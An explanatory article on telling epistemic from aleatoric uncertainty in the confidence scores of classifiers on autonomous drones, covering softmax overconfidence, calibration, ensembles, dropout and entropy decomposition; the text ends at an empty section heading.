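# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in what an autonomous agent displays

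## The two kinds of uncertainty and why an operator might care which one is present

Statisticians, engineers and machine-learning researchers usually divide the uncertainty in a prediction into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, dice) would remain, for a given sensor and set of inputs, even if the model had learned everything it could from the data. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge) comes from what the model has not learned. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a person who doesn't know whether a coin will land heads or tails, or whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". The person might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

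The distinction matters for autonomous agents, which are machines such as drones that collect and interpret sensor data with little human direction. People often have to act on these agents' reports, which usually give a single number for both kinds of uncertainty.

### What reaches the operator's screen

A reconnaissance drone might carry a camera and a classifier, a program trained on labelled images to sort new ones into categories. For each frame, the classifier computes a probability distribution, dividing 100% among the possible categories. The operator's screen shows the most probable category and its probability, which is called the confidence score.

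Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, measures how spread out such a distribution is. The sum runs over the answers, and the result is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Entropy is zero when one answer is certain. A 90/10 split between two answers has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and a 50/50 split has 1 bit, the maximum for two answers.

A classifier is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, check this by sorting predictions into bins by stated probability and plotting the fraction correct in each bin. But calibration is a property of averages. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare the kind of problem an operator faces to that of a patient who wants to know how reliable a test is in her own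 case, which the average over all patients does not tell her. Similarly, a classifier can have an excellent record over ten thousand frames and still have no basis for its score on the next one.

### Two frames with the same score

Suppose the drone's classifier has to choose between "armoured vehicle" and "truck", and on two occasions it gives 50% to each.

Frame A shows a vehicle of a well-known type, but from so far away that it is little more than a smudge. The training data contained many similar smudges, about half of them armoured vehicles and half trucks. Frame B is sharp enough for a person to count the wheels, but the vehicle has a camouflage pattern absent from the training data. The image is therefore an unfamiliar, or "out of distribution", input, and the even split is not based on experience with such vehicles.

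The entropy is 1 bit in both frames, but the operator can't use the two 50% figures in the same way. If the classifier is well calibrated on distant vehicles, about half of smudges like the one in frame A will be armoured, and the operator can plan on those odds. The 50% in frame B has no comparable basis. Flying closer may well resolve frame A, but in frame B it would only produce a sharper picture of the same unknown pattern. A human analyst who ignores the paint and looks at the hull might identify the vehicle in frame B at once.

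*Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues, 2018) draws nearly the same contrast in a diagram of training examples from two classes. One test point lies among many examples of both classes. According to the paper, a good classifier should put its belief in each class at around 0.5 and report low uncertainty. "Uncertainty" here is roughly what others call epistemic uncertainty. For another test point, far from all the examples, the classifier should report little belief in either class and high uncertainty. The lead author worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, and the paper's running scenario is a peacekeeping force choosing routes through a city where it has very little historical data.

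The two frames are cleaner than most real images, and each depends on a condition. Frame A is aleatoric only because the training data included blurred views. If the classifier had been trained only on crisp photographs, the smudge would be new to it and its uncertainty would be largely epistemic. Frame B is epistemic because the vehicle is easy to see but its camouflage pattern is new to the classifier. Camouflage can also produce aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection* (2025) attributes aleatoric uncertainty to animals that blend into foliage, since the picture itself then leaves several possibilities open.

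The 50% on frame B is also a simplification. Networks often misclassify particular images with high confidence, so a real classifier might well have called the vehicle a truck at 90%.

### From risk analysis to machine learning

The distinction is nearly as old as probability theory. Fox and Ülkümen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, find both kinds of uncertainty in the work of Pascal, who worked out with Fermat how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance and soon afterwards treated belief in God as a wager on something that is either true or false. Their modern example is the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Before the raid, President Obama judged bin Laden's presence there "a 55/45 situation", which was epistemic uncertainty because it came from missing knowledge about a fact. There was also aleatoric uncertainty about whether the raid would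 succeed, because that depended partly on chance, such as equipment failing on the night.

Risk analysts put the distinction to practical use. Stephen Hora's 1996 article on eliciting probabilities from experts, which uses hazardous waste management as its example, is a standard reference. The Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL cites it for showing that carefully separating the two kinds of uncertainty can strongly affect how analysts later process experts' judgements. PBL also lists older names for the two kinds, including "type A" and "type B", and "stochastic" and "subjective".

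Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?*, made the engineers' definition more pragmatic. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. They thought the labels useful for showing where more work could reduce uncertainty. They gave more weight to a less obvious reason for labelling correctly, which is that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on each other, and an analyst who mislabels it may miss the dependence.

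The difference matters when an operator considers several of the drone's detections together. If the classifier reports 50% on each of ten unrelated smudges like the one in frame A, the chance that all ten are armoured vehicles is one in 1,024, and the operator can reasonably expect a mixture. But if it reports 50% on each of ten vehicles in the new camouflage, and the enemy paints only one type of vehicle that way, then either all ten are armoured or all ten are trucks. The ten scores are then one guess repeated, and an operator who treats them as independent will badly underestimate the chance of meeting an armoured column.

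In machine learning, the terms appeared in scattered work by the early 2010s and spread widely after Kendall and Gal brought them into computer vision. Their paper opens with the first death in a car under assisted driving, in May 2016, when the perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They trained networks to label the parts of a scene and to estimate depth from a single image, and estimated each kind of uncertainty separately. Estimated aleatoric uncertainty was higher for distant objects, reflective surfaces and edges where one object hides another, which fits frame A. Epistemic uncertainty was higher for things rare in the training set, such as people in one of the depth datasets.

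Kendall and Gal then varied the training data. When a depth network went from a quarter of its training set to all of it, its average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 2.78, while its aleatoric variance barely changed (0.506 to 0.485). On unrelated indoor scenes, the fully trained network's epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and its aleatoric variance stayed low at 0.461. These results fit the definitions, but those for scene labelling fit less well. A network trained on road scenes showed almost nine times as much epistemic uncertainty on indoor scenes as on roads, but its aleatoric estimate also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. Kendall and Gal still concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar inputs. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) counts this claim among several misleading ones in a wider dispute over the definitions.

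Hüllermeier and Waegeman's 2021 survey in *Machine Learning* gave these strands a common vocabulary. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is now routine in applied work close to the drone's task. *Not All Confusion Is Equal* (2026), on telling similar aircraft apart in images, calls the separation standard but acknowledges recent doubts about how cleanly it can be done.

### A line that moves with the sensor

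The vehicle in Frame A is already either a truck or an armoured vehicle, so its type is not a matter of chance. In Fox and Ülkümen's account of everyday judgement, uncertainty is epistemic when the answer is settled but unknown, as it was when people wondered whether bin Laden was in the compound. Why, then, call the uncertainty in Frame A aleatoric?

The phrase "for a given sensor and set of inputs" resolves this. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use "aleatoric" for the spread of p(y | x), the probability of an answer y given the input x. Here the input is the smudge. Half of the vehicles that would produce that smudge are armoured, and no amount of training can reveal a difference that the image does not contain. The randomness is in the relation between images and vehicles, not in this particular vehicle.

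A change of input can therefore change the kind of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this with two classes that overlap when a model measures a single feature. In the overlap, even the best possible model can only give probabilities. Adding another feature may separate the classes completely, so that the "irreducible" uncertainty disappears. But a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty tends to rise as aleatoric uncertainty falls. If engineers gave the drone a thermal camera, and engine heat distinguished the two vehicles at long range, Frame A would have a definite answer in principle, but the classifier could not find it until someone had trained it on thermal images.

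Earthquake engineers had the same difficulty deciding what to show their clients. In the United States, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee recommended that analysts keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate and show users the epistemic part in full. A review panel objected in *Treatment of Uncertainty* (National Academies Press) that the size of the epistemic part depends on the analyst's choice of model. An analyst can model earthquakes as random events spread evenly over a region, or as the product of particular faults whose number and position are uncertain. When little is known about a site's faults, both models give about the same average estimated hazard, but the fault model contains far more epistemic uncertainty. A client who based a decision on the displayed epistemic part would therefore be responding to the analyst's choice of model.

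*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the labels as "functional rather than metaphysical". This is less of a problem for a single drone than for earthquake forecasts, because the camera, the list of answers and the classifier stay fixed during a flight, and the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is meaningful relative to them. The distinction is harder to apply when an operator compares several systems, because two classifiers with different sensors could label the same doubt about the same vehicle differently, and both labels could be right.

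The words "reducible" and "irreducible" can also mislead on a display. They describe whether more training data would reduce the model's uncertainty, but an operator in the field has other ways to reduce it. A lower pass can remove the "irreducible" uncertainty in frame A within minutes, whereas the "reducible" uncertainty in frame B may require labelled pictures of the new camouflage and a retrained model, which nobody will supply before the decision is due. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that the source of the uncertainty might be irrelevant to an agent that must decide at once. It matters when the agent can decline, wait or look for more information.

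### The argument from coalition operations

*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) makes the fullest case for showing military operators the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The team, which includes researchers from IBM, the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, has in mind a coalition that forms quickly to meet a changing threat.

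Such a coalition, they argue, would use a classifier in nearly the worst conditions for one. Its training data come from earlier operations in other places. Conditions then change as the campaign goes on, and adversaries try to deceive the system. The coalition lacks the time and staff to label much new data for retraining. Much of what the classifier receives will therefore be unfamiliar, so its past accuracy gives little assurance that its new classifications will be correct.

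An operator normally learns by experience where a machine tends to go wrong. This is harder in a coalition, where the available AI services change with location, network conditions and priorities, and some belong to partners whose software the operator has never used. The operator therefore needs "rapid trust calibration", which means setting the right level of trust quickly and case by case. Tomsett and colleagues propose that the machine support this by explaining its outputs and estimating both kinds of uncertainty. They consider the epistemic estimate particularly important because gaps in the training data are almost certain.

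In one example, an analyst watches for enemy vehicles through a remote camera. The model classifies a vehicle, and an explanation shows that it relied on the camouflage. The analyst knows that the enemy uses the same patterns on different vehicles, so he discounts the classification. Later, a vehicle appears in a newly developed pattern. The model outputs high epistemic uncertainty, so the analyst knows not to trust the label. An explanation alone could have done harm here, because it may be meaningless for an image so unlike the training data.

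The account of coalition conditions is persuasive and gives good reason to expect frame B to be common. The remedy also assumes that the model will report high epistemic uncertainty when the new pattern appears, and that the analyst will understand the warning and act on it. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that the available methods for estimating uncertainty have unsolved problems and that even judging the quality of the estimates is conceptually difficult. Their paper is a Perspective, which argues a position without an experiment, and they call their own example "somewhat contrived". They also had little research to draw on about how analysts would respond, since a survey they cite, by van der Bles and colleagues, had found no systematic studies of how epistemic uncertainty affects people's decisions.

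## What a single confidence score mixes together

The drone's classifier arrives at its 50% in three steps, and each of them throws information away. The early layers of the neural network convert the pixels into features, which are numbers recording how strongly particular patterns appear in the image. ViT-B/16, a widely used vision network, ends up with 768 of them. For each possible answer, the last layer then multiplies every feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. These totals are the raw scores, or logits. They can be of any size, positive or negative, so a final step, the softmax function, converts them into probabilities:

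pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Here fᵢ is the logit for answer i, and the sum runs over all the answers. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add up to 1. The largest of the resulting probabilities is the confidence score.

With two possible answers, the probability of the leading one depends only on the difference d between their logits and equals 1/(1 + e^−d). A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 5 gives 99.3%.

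### How both frames reach 50%

Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The training smudges behind frame A's score have evenly mixed labels, so the best fit is a pair of equal logits, and the classifier learns to output 50%.

No training image fixed the logits for the camouflage in frame B. The shape of the hull may add to one logit and the paint may add equally to the other, or the features may barely respond and leave both logits near zero. Suppose frame A produces logits of 3 and 3, and frame B produces 0.2 and 0.2. Softmax gives 50% for each class in both frames, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Displaying the largest logit would distinguish these two frames, but the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so nothing forces the overall level of the logits to mean anything in particular.

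According to Shin and Kim's *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), the confidence score of ViT-B/16 for any given image responds to small changes in the features along only one direction. The features can shift slightly in the other 767 directions with almost no effect on the score, even if the shift would show that the image is unlike anything in the training set.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested something close to the comparison between frames A and B. They used networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Some ImageNet photographs are ambiguous but familiar, as in frame A, because they show several objects and more than one label is right. Li and colleagues compared these with photographs of things from none of the 1,000 categories, and measured how well scores computed from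 the logits separated the two groups. The usual measure is the AUROC, which is the chance that the score correctly orders a random pair of images, one from each group. The AUROC was about 0.6, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### High scores on unfamiliar inputs

An operator who sees a score of 50% can at least tell that something is wrong, but an unfamiliar input can also produce a high score. Suppose the classifier has learned to associate trucks with the light and dark slats of a cargo bed, and that the logit difference in favour of "truck" equals the strength of this feature. An ordinary truck has a strength of 1 and gets 73%. If the new camouflage has bold stripes that activate the feature five times as strongly, the difference is 5 and the score is 99.3%, far higher than for the trucks the classifier learned from, even though it has never seen this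 pattern before.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this is a general property of a common type of network, built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits change linearly with the input. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it moves outwards in a fixed direction and eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there each logit changes at a constant rate, so the logit with the highest rate exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, and the confidence score approaches 100%.

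The theorem holds for almost every starting input, under three conditions. The network must be piecewise linear, which covers the usual fully connected, convolutional and residual layers if they use ReLU or leaky ReLU. No linear region may give two answers exactly the same rates of change, though Hein and colleagues think such a match hardly ever happens in a normally trained network. Finally, the input must be able to grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images from a drone's camera.

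Hein and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in which they scaled up images of random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they forced the scaled images back into the permitted brightness range, at least 98.7% still received confidence above 95% from each of the four ordinary networks they tried. The effect was milder with real photographs. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 95% on new pictures of the same kind and 80% on house numbers, which is still high for images that show neither animals nor vehicles.

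Many newer networks include layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard mean and spread. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such layer keeps a network's expected output within fixed bounds, however far the input lies from the training data. The proof concerns infinitely wide networks trained on squared error, which is not how engineers usually train classifiers. If the result also holds for ordinary classifiers, their confidence would not inevitably climb to 100% as inputs move further from the training data. They could still be very confident there, since a logit difference capped at 5 allows a score of 99.3%.

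### What rescaling can repair

Engineers can reduce overconfidence with temperature scaling, which takes little computation. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) describes it as still the most widely used correction of its kind. Engineers divide all the logits by one number, T, chosen to make the probabilities fit a set of labelled images held back from training. This works well as long as new images resemble the held-back ones.

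Temperature scaling can't move the striped vehicle below the ordinary truck in the confidence ranking. With T = 2, the truck drops from 73% to 62% and the striped vehicle from 99.3% to 92%, so the unfamiliar vehicle still ranks far above the familiar one. When there are only two possible answers, no choice of T can change the order of any two images. With more answers the order can change a little, but Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that this kind of rescaling rarely changes it much. They acknowledge that earlier studies disagree about the practical effect. One found that temperature scaling helped a classifier decide when to withhold an answer, and another argued that calibration could make such decisions worse.

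T also carries no information about unfamiliar inputs, because it is fitted only on familiar ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted T on clear images for models that classify satellite images, then added cloud. For one model under moderately heavy cloud, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a large 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues found that corrections applied after training fell short when the data changed, while ensembles, which are several models trained for the same task, stayed better calibrated.

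### Why the score often falls anyway

A confidence score can still be useful on unfamiliar images, although the discussion so far suggests it is worthless there and many papers on uncertainty say roughly the same. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel found that softmax probabilities were a poor guide to the actual chance of being right, but tended to be lower for wrong answers and for unfamiliar images. The plain score has been the standard baseline since.

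In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) try to explain why softmax confidence can separate familiar from unfamiliar images. In the tests they reviewed, it did so with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99, and methods designed for the purpose typically added only 0.01 to 0.05.

Pearce and colleagues argue that this is partly because a deep network acts as a filter. Its later layers respond to whatever distinguishes the training categories from one another, and an unrelated image seldom contains much of that. The resulting features are either weak, which leads to small logits and a flatter distribution, or combined in ways that match no category. To test the idea, they trained a network on tiny black-and-white digits and then showed it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns that got the highest confidence all resembled digits in some way.

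The other part is that training tends to spread the categories evenly, in directions as far apart as possible. This leaves large regions between them where confidence is low, and an input with an odd combination of features is likely to land there. When Pearce and colleagues froze the last layer in a worse arrangement, the network classified digits just as accurately but became much worse at spotting pictures of clothing.

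They also objected to the striped-truck kind of reasoning. In a diagram with two or three features, the obvious way to make an unfamiliar input is to magnify a familiar one, which drives the score up. But photographs of unfamiliar things are rarely magnified versions of familiar ones.

Their own measurements show why the score sometimes fails. They trained a network on each of five image sets in turn and used the other four as unfamiliar data. The entropy of the softmax probabilities gave an average AUROC of 0.884. Of the shortfall from a perfect 1, they attributed 0.042 to two causes combined: unfamiliar images landing in regions of very high confidence, and ambiguous familiar images that rightly have low confidence and so look unfamiliar. The remaining 0.074 came from overlap, where the network gives a familiar and an unfamiliar image the same features, so no score computed from those features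 can separate them. Networks pretrained on ImageNet largely avoided the problem and averaged 0.995.

These figures are encouraging, but they come from an easy version of the task. The unfamiliar images came from unrelated collections, such as clothing for a network trained on digits, and the familiar ones were mostly unambiguous. Pearce and colleagues warn that the score may do worse on other kinds of unfamiliar data. For example, a vehicle in new paint still has wheels and a hull, so the filter will let many such images through.

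A score with a good AUROC can also fail to flag most unfamiliar inputs. In the experiments by Hein and colleagues, the network trained on CIFAR-10 separated CIFAR-10 images from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.85, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Li and colleagues applied the same threshold rule to 14 ImageNet networks, and on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed.

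### How well the plain score catches errors

An operator may care more about whether the answer is wrong than about whether the image is unfamiliar. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers had neglected this goal. Different groups had developed competing scores for detecting wrong answers, and each tested its own on a narrow range of problems.

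Jaeger and colleagues compared the competing scores on six image sets, including wildlife photographs and microscope slides of tissue, using both an older convolutional network and a vision transformer. Some test images resembled the training data. Others had noise or blur, showed new varieties of a known category, or belonged to no known category. For each score, they rejected the least confident answers, measured the error rate among the rest, and averaged that rate over all possible rejection thresholds. On their scale, a result of 105 means an average error rate of 10.5%, so lower is better.

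None of the published methods beat the softmax baseline across the whole range of tests. On familiar wildlife photographs, the convolutional network's plain softmax score achieved 62.3 (lower is better), while three methods built specifically to catch errors achieved 95.8, 101 and 143. On familiar tissue slides, however, one of those three methods halved the baseline's result, from 10.1 to 5.0. Jaeger and colleagues also counted a second version of softmax as a baseline, averaging its output over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off. This average was often better than the score from a single run.

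For the vision transformer, the main rival was a score based on how far an image's features lie from those of the training data.

| Test images | Plain score | Distance-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs, familiar | 86.1 | 188 |
| New varieties of known categories | 105 | 159 |
| Everyday objects with noise, blur and similar damage | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| House numbers, with some digits absent from training | 147 | 124 |
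| House numbers mixed with pictures of objects | 52.7 | 48.8 |

In frame B, new paint on a known type of vehicle leaves the right answer unchanged, as in the second and third rows, where the plain score was clearly better. If the vehicle's type were missing from the classifier's list, the case would resemble the last two rows, where the distance-based score had a modest lead.

Later work mostly confirms this. Shin and Kim ran the largest recent comparison, testing 19 rivals to the softmax score on five ImageNet networks, with 77 kinds of altered or unusual images for each. In their main results, which cover three of the networks, no rival that worked without the softmax score beat it on average. Replacing it with the largest logit, the remedy considered above for frames A and B, lowered the AUROC for catching errors on ViT-B/16 from 0.854 to 0.802. Shin and Kim's own method combines the softmax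 score with a measure of how typical the leftover features are for the predicted category. It almost never did worse than the softmax score alone, but the average gain was small, from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.832 to 0.841 on the network where the softmax score was weakest.

*ShiftGuard* (2026) likewise found that confidence-based scores matched or beat distance-based ones at ranking errors, though only on clean, familiar images. But *RAT* (2025) reports that a score based on how much an image must change to flip the classifier's answer outperformed the baseline on many tests. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, Shin and Kim also found that a rival score had a slightly higher average than either the plain score or their own. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) summarizes the literature as showing that elaborate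 alternatives rarely outperform the simple scores, and cites a medical-image benchmark in which no single score dominated.

This is compatible with the AUROC of 0.6 that Li and colleagues found, because the tasks are different. A score used to catch errors has to be low for both the smudge and the new camouflage, but it doesn't have to distinguish between them. Mixing the two kinds of uncertainty even helps here, since both lead to wrong answers. The plain score is therefore a strong candidate for deciding which detections a person should check, but a poor guide to whether that person should fly closer or distrust the classifier altogether.

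Even for the first purpose, a good ranking helps only if the display preserves it. Jaeger and colleagues found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounded many of the vision transformer's highest scores to exactly 1, which erased their order. On one image set, this reduced the AUROC for catching errors from 0.944 to 0.889. A display that shows whole percentages rounds much more coarsely.

The operator also needs a threshold, and one chosen on familiar data can give much lower accuracy on other data. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) set a threshold on the plain score of a classifier for retinal photographs so that 95% of accepted answers would be right. On new images from the original source, 94.7% of accepted answers were right. On two outside collections, the figures were 85.0% and 66.5%, even though the classifier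 had rejected a third or more of the images.

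## Separating the two by disagreement among several models

A single network's output distribution for an image doesn't show how much it depends on accidents of training. The most common way to find out is to compare predictions for the same image from several networks that fit the training data about equally well. On frame A, the distant smudge, they should all predict close to the 50% they learned from the training data. On frame B, the vehicle in new camouflage, the training data did not determine the answer, so their predictions may differ.

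### Where the predictions come from

The idea comes from Bayesian inference. A Bayesian model uses every possible set of weights rather than just one. Each set has a probability that reflects how well it explains the training data, and the model's prediction is the average over all the sets, weighted by those probabilities. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a modern network, so engineers approximate it with a handful of predictions.

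The simplest method is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as an alternative to Bayesian methods. They train several networks of the same design, five by default, and average their probabilities. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the random order in which they process the training images. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, an older practice, made results worse in their experiments. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct images, and deep networks perform better with more data. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) calls deep ensembles the empirical state of the art for large models.

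Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it after training. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) left it on and ran the same input through the network many times, with different units off each time. They showed mathematically that this approximates Bayesian inference in a certain family of probabilistic models. The method works on any network trained with dropout.

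Other approximations work on the weights directly. Variational inference learns a mean and a spread for every weight, which doubles the number of parameters. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the weights of a trained network, using the curvature of the training loss. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) simplifies this by assuming that all weights are equally uncertain. Its epistemic estimate then only measures how sharply the output would change if the weights shifted a little, and takes one forward and one backward pass. On small artificial problems, the estimate's rank correlation with a much more careful Bayesian computation ranged from 0.44 to 0.99.

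### The cost on a small drone

Each extra prediction usually takes about as much computing as the first. An ensemble also multiplies training and storage, since every member has its own weights. Dropout avoids the extra storage but still requires repeated passes. Kendall and Gal used 50 passes per image and found that this often made prediction 50 times slower. Their network took 150 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, so 50 passes would take 7.5 seconds. Using dropout in only the last few layers takes much less computing, because the earlier layers then run only once.

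*UfM* (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2026) reports the time and memory an ensemble needs on a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer for robots, in its 30-watt mode. The main network, which estimates depth from a single camera image, took 27 milliseconds and 138 megabytes. Expanding it to an ensemble of ten added 252 milliseconds and 1,245 megabytes. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would cover 0.4 metres between results with the single network and about 4 metres with the ensemble. Ensembles of smaller networks are more practical. Ten copies of a compact network called FastDepth took 124 milliseconds and 158 megabytes in all, only 20 megabytes more than one copy of the larger network.

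They also measured the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, on 100 indoor video sequences unlike the training data.

| Method | Added energy per image (millijoules) | Added memory (megabytes) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network with a learned noise estimate | 10 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Dropout, ten passes | 1,854 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Ensemble of ten | 1,857 | 1,245 | 0.17 |
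| Ensemble of ten, one member per video frame | 66 | 1,245 | 0.12 |
| One network, comparing video frames | 61 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

Dropout used as much energy as the ensemble and was no better calibrated than the single network, although Sudhakar and colleagues applied it only to the second half of the network. The last two rows show their own method, which uses less energy. It runs one network per video frame and compares the predictions for the same region of space as the camera moves.

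This is a good trade-off for a drone that films continuously, but it doesn't replace an ensemble for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. The last row involves no disagreement among models, yet its calibration error is nearly as low as when ten members take turns. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing views, and views can differ for aleatoric reasons too, such as a change in the light. Sudhakar and colleagues acknowledge that these sources are hard to separate. Their method also assumes that nothing in the scene moves, which is false when the drone is filming a moving convoy.

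### The entropy decomposition

Once several predictions are available, a standard formula divides the uncertainty in two. Suppose N models give the distributions p₁ to p_N for one image, and q is their average. Then, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, set it out:

total = H(q)

aleatoric = (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ)

epistemic = total − aleatoric

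The total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction, and the aleatoric part is the average entropy of their individual predictions. Researchers usually compute these with natural logarithms, so an even split between two answers has an entropy of 0.693 nats rather than 1 bit.

Suppose the drone carries four models. On frame A, all four give 50% to each answer. On frame B, two give "armoured vehicle" 99% and the other two give it 1%.

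| | Probability of "armoured vehicle" | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame A | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Frame B | 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The averaged score is 50% in both frames, so the total entropy is 0.693 in both. In frame A, each single prediction has an entropy of 0.693, so disagreement adds nothing. In frame B, each single prediction has an entropy of −(0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01) = 0.056, and the remaining 0.637 comes from disagreement among the models.

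Information theorists call this remainder the mutual information between the model and the answer. It measures how much one would learn about the predicted answer by finding out which model made the prediction. In frame A one would learn nothing, because all four models make the same prediction, while in frame B knowing the model would almost determine the predicted answer.

The low aleatoric figure for frame B may be unreliable, because it averages noise estimates from four models, two of which must be badly wrong about this vehicle. *JUCAL* (2026), which describes the same two patterns, recommends reading such a split only as high epistemic uncertainty, even though in theory it also implies low aleatoric uncertainty.

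Four models are also a small sample. Suppose training is equally likely to produce a network confident of "armoured vehicle" or one confident of "truck". Four such networks will all agree one time in eight, and the display will then show 99% or 1% with no epistemic uncertainty. With ten networks, the chance drops to one in 512. Christensen and colleagues note that small samples underestimate epistemic uncertainty on average, and in their tests larger ensembles were better at detecting unfamiliar images. They also discuss two wider complaints about the formula, that its two parts tend to rise and fall together and that the epistemic part shrinks as networks get larger (epistemic collapse).

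### Variances for range, speed and single answers

A drone also estimates quantities such as range and speed, for which variance is the more natural measure. In the method of Kendall and Gal, each prediction consists of an estimate ŷ and a variance σ̂² for the noise around it. The total over several predictions is

variance ≈ [mean of ŷ² − (mean of ŷ)²] + mean of σ̂²

The bracket is the spread of the estimates and gives the epistemic part. The last term is the aleatoric part.

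Suppose all four models estimate that a vehicle is 800 metres away, with a standard deviation of 50 metres. The aleatoric variance is 2,500 and the epistemic variance is zero. For another vehicle, two models estimate 750 metres and two estimate 850, each with a standard deviation of 10. The epistemic variance is then 2,500 and the aleatoric variance is 100. A display that gives only the overall estimate and its total uncertainty would show 800 metres, plus or minus about 50, for both vehicles.

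The training images don't need noise labels. For each example the training loss is (y − ŷ)²/2σ̂² + ½ log σ̂², where y is the true value. A larger σ̂² reduces the penalty for an error but raises the second term, so the loss is lowest when σ̂² matches the typical squared error on similar inputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use essentially the same loss and the same formula for ensembles. On a small test problem, they found that the spread of the estimates alone was a worse guide to the uncertainty than the spread combined with the learned noise.

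Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, used variance to measure uncertainty in classification by treating each category as a separate yes-or-no question. If θ is the probability that a model gives to "armoured vehicle", the aleatoric part is the mean of θ(1 − θ) across the models, and the epistemic part is the variance of θ. Frame A then has an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.25 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0, and frame B has about 0.01 and 0.24.

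These variances, added up over all the categories, performed about as well as entropy. When an ensemble trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles had to identify house numbers as unfamiliar, the AUROC was 0.761 with variance and 0.760 with mutual information. The advantage of variance is that it gives a figure for each category. Sale and colleagues show a scan of a patient with several tumours, for which their ensemble had negligible epistemic uncertainty about melanoma but a lot about lung cancer and lymphoma. Doctors would then know to label more examples of those two diseases rather than melanoma.

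### Which answer the models disagree about

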